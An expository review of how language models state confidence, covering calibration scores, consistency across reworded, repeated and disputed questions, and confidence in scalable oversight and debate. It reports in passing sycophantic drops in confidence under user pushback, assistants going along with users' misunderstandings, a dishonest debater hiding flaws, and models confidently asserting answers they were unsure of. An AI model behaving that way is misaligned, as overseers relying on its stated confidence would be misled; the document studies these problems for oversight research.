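# Calibration on isolated questions and consistency of confidence across rewording, repetition and pushback

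## Stated confidence, and why overseers of AI ask for it

A language model can give a probability that its answer is right. Most research on these figures concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Researchers test calibration over many questions, usually asking each one once, so the results don't show whether the model would give the same figure again if a user reworded the question, repeated it in a new session or disputed the answer. This consistency of confidence matters to anyone who has to rely on the figure because they cannot check the answer.

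Suppose a user asks a model "Where was Charles Babbage born?" and requests a confidence with the answer. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) uses this question as an illustration; the figures here are invented. The model answers London, at 80%. If the user had instead asked "What was Charles Babbage's birthplace?", it would have answered London at 95%. When the user repeats the original question in a new session, the model answers London at 65%. When the user returns to the first conversation and types "I think that's wrong", the model keeps its answer but lowers its confidence to 40%.

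London is the right answer, but suppose the user can't check that and has to interpret confidence figures of 80%, 95%, 65% and 40%. Averaging them gives 70%, but this treats the reply to the user's objection like the other three. Unlike the others, that reply may reflect new information, or only the user's displeasure. The user could also take the lowest figure to be safe, or decide that the model has no settled confidence in London. Someone who had asked only once would have seen one of the four figures and had no reason to suspect the others.

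### Five ways to obtain a confidence

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model the question and its own full response, then asks it to rate its confidence that the response is correct from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Podolak and Verma have the model give its answer and a confidence percentage in one reply. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for the two best guesses, with a probability for each.

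Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offer the model five confidence labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and convert each to a fixed probability, so the final number is partly the researchers' choice. They also let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. A model that tried to maximize its average score would therefore answer at 80% and pass at 65%, but its choice would show only whether its confidence was above or below two thirds.

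Researchers who can see a model's output layer do not need to ask. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. The token probability of an answer is the product of these probabilities over its tokens, each one conditional on the text before it. For a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* writes it as

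$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t}).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of two tokens, 0.9 and 0.8, gives 0.72. Long answers get low scores this way simply because they are long, so *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which is 0.85 for the same two tokens. Neither number is exactly the probability that the answer is right. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name London but split it among "London", "London, England" and "He was born in London", so each wording gets a small share. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem on multiple-choice questions by listing lettered options in the prompt, so that every answer is a single token.

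For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues use a measure called P(True). They let the model answer, then present that answer in a new prompt as a proposed answer and ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the output layer gives to (A), which the researcher reads directly because the visible reply is only a letter. It is also a token probability, but for a verdict on the answer rather than for the answer's own words.

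Repeated sampling measures confidence without access to the output layer. A researcher asks the model the same question several times and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. One of Kadavath and colleagues' example prompts lists five sampled answers to who was the third president of the United States: Jefferson twice, and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. This puts the confidence in Jefferson, the right answer, at 40%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes, which is zero when all replies agree and rises as they vary more. In Podolak and Verma's illustration, five replies of Cambridge and two of London to the Babbage question give 0.86 bits. That figure measures the spread of the replies and is not a probability, and the majority answer in this case is wrong.

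The remaining way is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal activity as it processes a prompt. What a probe measures depends on what the researcher trains it to predict. Ghosh and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's sampled answers will disagree with one another, not whether they are correct. Kadavath and colleagues train something similar, an extra output head that estimates, before the model has proposed any answer, the probability that it can answer a question. For each training question they sample 30 answers; if 20 are right, the training data contain the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They also trained the model to state this probability in words, by answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%.

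Only that last version produces *stated confidence*, the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers when asked. The 0–100 figure counts, and so does a phrase such as "fairly confident". The answer-or-pass choice is a borderline case because it gives no probability. Token probability, P(True), agreement among samples and probes do not count. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between explicit confidence, which the model puts into text, and implicit confidence, which an observer infers.

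Many studies of "LLM confidence" measure one of the implicit signals rather than stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues argue that stated confidence, probes and agreement among samples are different signals, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods of estimating confidence under changes of language, and only one of them uses stated confidence. A finding about token probability may not carry over to the percentage that a user reads on the screen.

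Some of the terms in this literature are confusing. "Self-consistency" usually means agreement among sampled *answers*. The model in the Babbage example is self-consistent in this sense because it answers London all four times, even though its confidence varies. Some papers also use the term "faithful calibration", which *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) defines as a match between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. A model could meet that definition and still be wrong far more often than its percentages suggest.

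It is also unclear what a stated percentage represents. Podolak and Verma write that there is no scientific consensus on this, and suggest that the model might be sampling from its own distribution of answers, recalling similar training examples, or just guessing. Overseers ask for a percentage largely because anyone can get one with a single question in a chat window. A probe requires access to the network's internals, and semantic entropy requires perhaps ten extra replies.

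### Confidence in scalable oversight

A confidence figure is most useful to people who supervise work they cannot fully check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called this problem *scalable oversight* and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. Ideally the robot's reward would depend on how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training run, so the designers rely on signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues consider an overseer who lacks skill as well as time. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of what the task requires. The term now also covers methods that help people, or weaker models they trust, supervise work they cannot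 fully check. Much of the research aims at better training signals, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that after deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The more elaborate protocols are still research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

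Overseers can use confidence to decide which answers to check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a rule for content moderation under which the system accepts a model's decision if a score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. The score can be based on stated confidence and token probabilities, among other signals. The threshold depends on the costs of a review and of an undetected error. Suppose a review costs $1 and catches every error, while an undetected error costs $10. Accepting an answer that has probability $p$ of being right then costs $10(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is less than the cost of a review when $p$ is above 90%. With that threshold, the system would accept the reply to the reworded question about Babbage, which stated 95% confidence, and send the other three replies to the reviewer, although all four give the same answer.

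Often no reviewer is available, or the reviewer knows less than the model does. The overseer must then weigh the model's answer as testimony, somewhat as a court weighs an expert witness's. Steyvers and Peters make the case for confidence on the ground that people who take advice from language models need to know when it is dependable. Liu and colleagues give a clinical example, in which a system should answer "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key facts about the patient are missing, so that the case goes to a doctor. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, study overseers who know that a model is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". These overseers have only an overall estimate of the model's reliability. A separate confidence for each answer could help them identify the wrong ones, provided that it falls when the model is wrong.

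Confidence also has a part in debate, a form of oversight in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The judge may be a person or another model, and the judge's prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) asks for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. Researchers can question the debaters too. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) collects each side's confidence of winning in every round. Only one side can win, so before either has seen the other's arguments the sensible figure is 50%, and two opponents who both report 70% cannot both be well judged. (This is confidence in winning, which in a debate with a fallible judge is not the same as confidence in being right.)

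*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theoretical design in which one debater only assigns probabilities. It addresses a weakness of earlier protocols, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw, even when both know there is one. In the new design, a "prover" splits the question into subclaims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and must commit to whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw where neither side can find it, the estimator can give every subclaim a low probability, and the prover cannot show which probability is unreasonable. Some correct arguments also fail, because an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion does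 not depend on very small changes in the subclaims' probabilities.

### Rewording, repetition and pushback

Overseers who doubt an answer tend to ask again, and Bowman and colleagues designed their experiment to allow this. Participants answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, and they could press a reset button that cleared the conversation from the model's context but left it on their screen. Some tried several approaches to each question and reset between them, which one participant described as a way to cross-examine the assistant.

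Asking again can mean rewording, repetition or pushback. Rewording changes the prompt but not its meaning, either in the question or in the instruction that asks for a confidence. Babbage's birthplace does not depend on how anyone phrases the question, so if the answer stays the same, the confidence should too. Xia and colleagues add that the confidence should be free to change when the meaning of the answer changes, because Cambridge may well deserve a different figure from London. Some new phrasings do more than reword the question. For example, "Was Babbage born in London?" includes a possible answer, which a model might reasonably treat as a hint.

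Testing repetition means giving the model the identical prompt in a new session, where it can't see its earlier answer. The reply can still differ because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. Asking twice within one conversation is a different test, since the model can see its earlier answer and may simply copy the figure. Random variation also makes it harder to compare wordings. In the Babbage example, the same words produced 80% in one session and 65% in another, so random variation alone may explain the 95% after rewording. To deal with this, Xia and colleagues compare prompts using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

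Rewording or repeating a question changes nothing relevant to the answer. Pushback, a user's disagreement with or without a reason, can be different because it is sometimes evidence. A user who has seen the parish register may know something about Babbage that the model does not, while a user who objects to every answer gives it no information about him. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) deals with conversations in which information accumulates from turn to turn, and a model's confidence should change with that information. Bowman and colleagues' participants found that their assistant accepted their corrections, which kept it useful after they had spotted a mistake, but that it also sometimes went along with their misunderstandings. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's tendency to move towards the user's view because it is the user's view. The fall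 from 80% to 40% after "I think that's wrong" could be sycophancy or a fair response to someone who might know better, and the two figures alone do not show which.

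## How calibration is measured on isolated questions

Write $C$ for the confidence that a model states and $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it states. This is a condition on groups of answers. A single answer at 80% is either right or wrong, so researchers need many questions, and their choice of questions affects the result. A model that states 80% for everything is calibrated on a test where it gets 80% right and badly overconfident on a harder one.

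### Three scores for ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives a confidence with each answer (the figures are invented).

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
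| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 30% | wrong | 0.09 |
| 10 | 30% | wrong | 0.09 |

The most common score is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b \rvert.$$

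The answers at 90% are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. Those at 60% are also right 75% of the time, the same gap in the other direction. Both answers at 30% are wrong, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is therefore $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.18$.

The absolute values stop underconfidence in one bin from cancelling overconfidence in another, but they also hide the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 66% minus 60%, or 6 points.

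Ten answers are far too few to judge a model's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get at least one of four 90% answers wrong about a third of the time. Chance alone also pushes that model's ECE above zero, because absolute gaps cannot cancel, and the effect is larger when the bins hold few answers.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean of the last column, $1.86 / 10 = 0.186$, and lower is better. If a model's real chance of being right is $q$ and it states $p$, its average penalty is

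$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With a 70% chance of being right, a model loses 0.21 on average if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%, so exaggeration doesn't pay. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

*AUROC* measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 90% ranks above three wrong ones and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Each of the three at 60% ranks above two and ties with one, for 2.5. The total is 18 points out of 24, or 0.75, where random confidences would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would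 leave it at 0.75 but raise the ECE to 0.33.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, and a standard formula separates them. Let $p_k$ be the confidence in group $k$, $a_k$ the accuracy in that group and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy, also called the base rate. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1 - \bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

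For the ten answers this is $0.036 - 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.186$. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between the model's confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right and is largest when half of them are.

Now suppose another model gives the same ten answers but states 60% every time. All its answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated on this test, and a researcher who looked only at ECE would prefer it to the first model. But its confidence doesn't help an overseer decide which answers to check. Its resolution is zero, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the first model's 0.186.

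Bad calibration is also easier to repair than bad resolution. If the pattern in the table held on new questions, a user could read both 90% and 60% as 75%, and 30% as zero, which would lower the Brier score to 0.15. No such relabelling can help with a model that always states 60%. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used the output layer to repair the calibration of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, when it chose between two answers in simple visual tasks. They divided the difference between the output layer's scores for the two answers by a single fitted constant and converted the result to a probability, which was well calibrated on 2,000 held-out trials per task.

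### Bins, answer strings and scoring contexts

ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins. If the ten answers go into two bins, split at 50%, the upper bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Its gap disappears, and the ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.06, although no answer or confidence has changed.

Published studies draw their bins differently. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of equal width, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. *ConfidenceBench* also reports a smoothed ECE, which has no bin boundaries. Smoothing raises the ECE of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.086 to 0.115 and lowers that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.069 to 0.059, so the difference between the two models grows from 0.017 to 0.056.

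Other choices can matter more than the bins. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each reply gave the model's best guess and its stated probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed and measured the token probability of the answer, changing only the text before the answer. The "bare" context was the question followed by "Answer:". The "guess" context was the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a confidence.

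The average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the guess context. Their ranking by token probability also changed, which raised its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence did not change, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than token probability if they used the bare context, but worse if they used the guess context.

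Average ECE was almost the same in the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308), but this is misleading because the direction of the error changed. Token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the guess context. Within individual settings, changing the context shifted the ECE difference between the two signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of that difference in the bare context (0.304). In 8 settings, it reversed which signal had the lower ECE. Changing how ECE was estimated shifted the difference by at most 0.027.

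Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Little changed when Kim and Kang kept the plain question and only moved the word "Answer:" into the model's turn. An instruction to give a short guess caused a large change, even when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. A correction fitted in one context, like the constant in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, also didn't work in the other.

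The grading rule also affects measured calibration. By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so "London, England" would pass for "London" but fail under exact matching. On the three datasets where they could compare the two rules, exact matching lowered accuracy by about 11 points. In the bare context, it also changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.181. Stated confidence there was above accuracy and token probability was mostly below it, so stricter grading made stated confidence look worse calibrated and token probability look better.

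Stated confidence also depends on which answer string the model rates. On the trivia dataset, which lists several accepted spellings, Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer and had the model write only the probability. The models gave the main reference spelling 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were right. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the reference answer raised confidence by only 0.056. The models may give higher ratings to the spelling they would have used themselves, since the reference spelling matched their own correct answer in 77% of cases and the first alternative did in 18%.

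These experiments cover short factual answers in English. The context shift also appeared in four larger open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

### From the early studies to current models

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Later studies disagreed about stated confidence. In Kim and Kang's summary, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities from sampling, while *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues also found that stated confidence was often too high, though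 calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

The biggest change since then is that many models now reason at length before they answer. Podolak and Verma varied the amount of reasoning in DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 270 questions. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, longer reasoning improved the AUROC but not accuracy. The model remained overconfident, with stated confidence averaging about 80% when it was wrong.

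Michael and colleagues found a similar difference between models on a test where the right confidence can be calculated exactly from US life tables. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models.

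The best models of early 2026 do well on ConfidenceBench, which has 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are about things the model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times each and gave the same questions to one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The last column of the table below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each participant would have received for giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

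| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

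Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score comes more from accuracy and Claude's more from its confidence figures. By the same comparison, the volunteer's confidences were the most informative. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%, which scores 0.1875. Five models did worse than this, including Claude Opus 4.1. Its result is less damning because the guesser benefits from being wrong so predictably, and because Claude Opus 4.1 still did better than it would have by stating its own accuracy every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not do better than that, and mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%, with little relation to whether it was right. The prompt made the test easier by explaining that 25 means a random guess, since 25 is a sensible figure for the unknowable questions.

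Measured calibration error is much higher on harder questions. Scale AI calculates it from models' stated confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions. It uses the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does (0.19 instead of 0.18 for the ten answers above). The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's February 2026 figures as 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Two of these models have an ECE below 10 points on ConfidenceBench. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the measured error. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question counts as overconfident.

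Difficulty probably explains more of it. Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across six question sets and 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. When the models had to guess an age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence, but their true chance of being right was 10%. People show the same "hard-easy effect". A simple explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy directly, while confidence is only loosely related to accuracy.

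Newer models also differ considerably in calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on filling gaps in proofs, and higher errors for the other models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering from documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly every answer. On clean documents, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 83%. The model therefore behaved much like the one that always states 60%, except that its nearly constant confidence was too high. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated on clean documents, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

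Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contain no ECE or Brier score in their honesty sections. The first card reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which the model may decline to answer. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. Like Ghosh and colleagues' choice between answering and passing, this shows at most whether the model's confidence is above a threshold, here 50%. The Opus 5 card includes a test called "overconfidence", but it checks whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

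The worst recent result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each and then tried to resolve them. Excluding problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model resolved 9 problems, or 10%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

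The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would resolve. The evidence for the ranking is thin, because five of the nine successes came from two groups of linked problems. The model had also picked the problems for their high probabilities, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. It was also forecasting its future success, which may be harder than judging an answer it has already written.

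### What the standard test holds fixed

Each of these tests uses only one wording. ConfidenceBench adds the same request for a probability to every question, so its scores might differ with another request. Most of the tests also ask each question only once. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran theirs three times, and the ECE of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by only about 0.009 between runs. But that ECE is an average over 200 questions, so the confidence on individual questions could have changed much more, with rises on some offsetting falls on others. In all of the tests, the model states its confidence before any user has reacted to the answer, so the scores do not measure calibration later in a conversation.

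## How a model can be calibrated and inconsistent, or consistent and wrong

Three invented models show that a model can be well calibrated but inconsistent, or consistent but poorly calibrated. In all three, rewording a question can change the model's confidence but not its answer.

### A noisy model, a calibrated model and an overconfident model

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question. Each question has two wordings, and the model states 60% confidence for one and 80% for the other, with the higher figure going to either wording at random. Answers at both confidence levels are right 70% of the time, so the model's ECE is 0.10.

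A researcher who used only one of the wordings would also measure 0.10, but couldn't tell the noisy model from one that was consistently 60% confident in half its answers and 80% confident in the rest. The test would mislead more if one wording always produced 60% and the other always 80%. Testing with the 60% wording would then make the model look 10 points too cautious, and adding 10 points to every figure would correct the results for that wording but leave those for the other 20 points too high. If the benchmark used a third wording that always produced 70%, the measured ECE would be zero, but users of the first two wordings would still get 60% and 80%.

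Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance on each hard one. With one wording, it states 70% confidence on every question. With another, it states 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. The model has an ECE of zero with either wording, and also on a test that mixes them, yet its confidence on every question differs by 20 points between the two wordings.

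Unlike the noisy model, this calibrated model is more accurate when it reports higher confidence. Calibration allows confidence to vary as long as accuracy varies with it. The sharp wording is still much more useful, with a Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.74 instead of 0.5. If a review costs \$1 and an undetected error costs \$5, an overseer should accept answers without review when confidence is above 80%. With the flat wording, the overseer reviews everything, at \$1 per answer. With the sharp wording, the overseer can skip the easy half, and the average cost per answer falls to \$0.75.

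Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme example from weather forecasting. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

The overconfident model gives 95% confidence for every answer, however the question is worded, and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly consistent, but its ECE is 0.35. A user who tests an answer by rewording the question will get 95% each time, and could easily take that as a sign that the answer is right.

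Xia and colleagues measure how consistent a model's confidence is across prompts. For each question, they take the standard deviation of the confidences over the prompts that led to equivalent answers, then subtract the average of these standard deviations from 1. The overconfident model scores a perfect 1 and the noisy and calibrated models both score 0.90, so this score is a poor way to rank these models on accuracy.

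A confidence estimator can be both calibrated and consistent and still fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and an estimator that based its confidence on the difficulty of the question and ignored the answers. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, and it was perfectly stable because every answer to a question got the same figure. It would therefore have given London and Cambridge the same confidence as Babbage's birthplace. For this reason, Xia and colleagues measure sensitivity separately, and this estimator scores zero on it.

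### What averaging repairs

The Brier score gives inconsistency a price. Suppose a model judges one answer $K$ times, with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_K$ whose average is $\bar c$, and let $y$ be the outcome (1 or 0). Each error splits into two parts, $c_k - y = (c_k - \bar c) + (\bar c - y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the $K$ judgements produces a cross term, $2(\bar c - y)$ times the average of $c_k - \bar c$, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. What remains is

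$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_k - y)^2 = (\bar c - y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_k - \bar c)^2.$$

The mean Brier score is the squared error of the average confidence plus the variance of the confidences. If a model gives confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 in an answer that turns out to be right, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.09. The average confidence is 0.75, so its squared error is 0.0625. Adding the variance of 0.0275 gives the same 0.09.

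An overseer who replaces the four figures with their average therefore removes the variance but leaves the rest of the error. The average's score can't be worse than the mean of the four individual scores, though it can be worse than the best of them. Here 0.9 alone would have scored 0.01.

If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the squared error of the average has expected value $(\bar c - q)^2 + q(1-q)$, by the formula for the average penalty in the previous section. The first term is the error that all the judgements share. The second is the expected penalty for even a perfect forecaster. If every answer from the overconfident model has a 60% chance of being right, the parts for the three invented models are as follows.

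| Model | Shared error | Variance | Unavoidable | Mean Brier score | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Overconfident | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 | 0.3625 |

Averaging fully corrects the noisy model, because the average of 60% and 80% is the right figure, but it doesn't help the overconfident one.

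Averaging the calibrated model's confidences across the two wordings makes them miscalibrated, even though each wording is perfectly calibrated on its own. The average is 80% for the easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 60% for the hard ones, which it gets right half the time. The Brier score is better than the mean of the two wordings' scores, but the ECE rises from zero to 0.10. The sharp wording alone would have scored better on both measures, so it can be worth finding out why the confidences differ before averaging them.

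### Coherence and the Dutch book

Philosophers and statisticians have long argued that probabilities should be consistent because inconsistent ones allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookmaker who puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the same value on an identical contract for Molly. He values a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins at four ounces. A bettor can buy the two separate contracts from him for two ounces in total and sell him the combined one for four. If either horse wins, the payouts cancel, so the bettor gains two ounces regardless of the result.

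In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of personal probability on betting prices. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Coherent prices must obey the laws of probability: none is negative, a certain event has probability one, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

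Inconsistent confidence across wordings is an especially simple violation. A model's stated confidence can be treated as its price for a ticket that pays \$1 if the answer is right. A bettor can buy the ticket from the noisy model for 60 cents in one wording and sell it back for 80 cents in the other, earning 20 cents whether or not the answer is right. The same trade earns the same profit from the calibrated model on every question. It fails against the overconfident model, which has only one price. A bettor who knew that model's real accuracy could sell it tickets for 95 cents that are worth 60 cents on average, but could lose money on any one of them.

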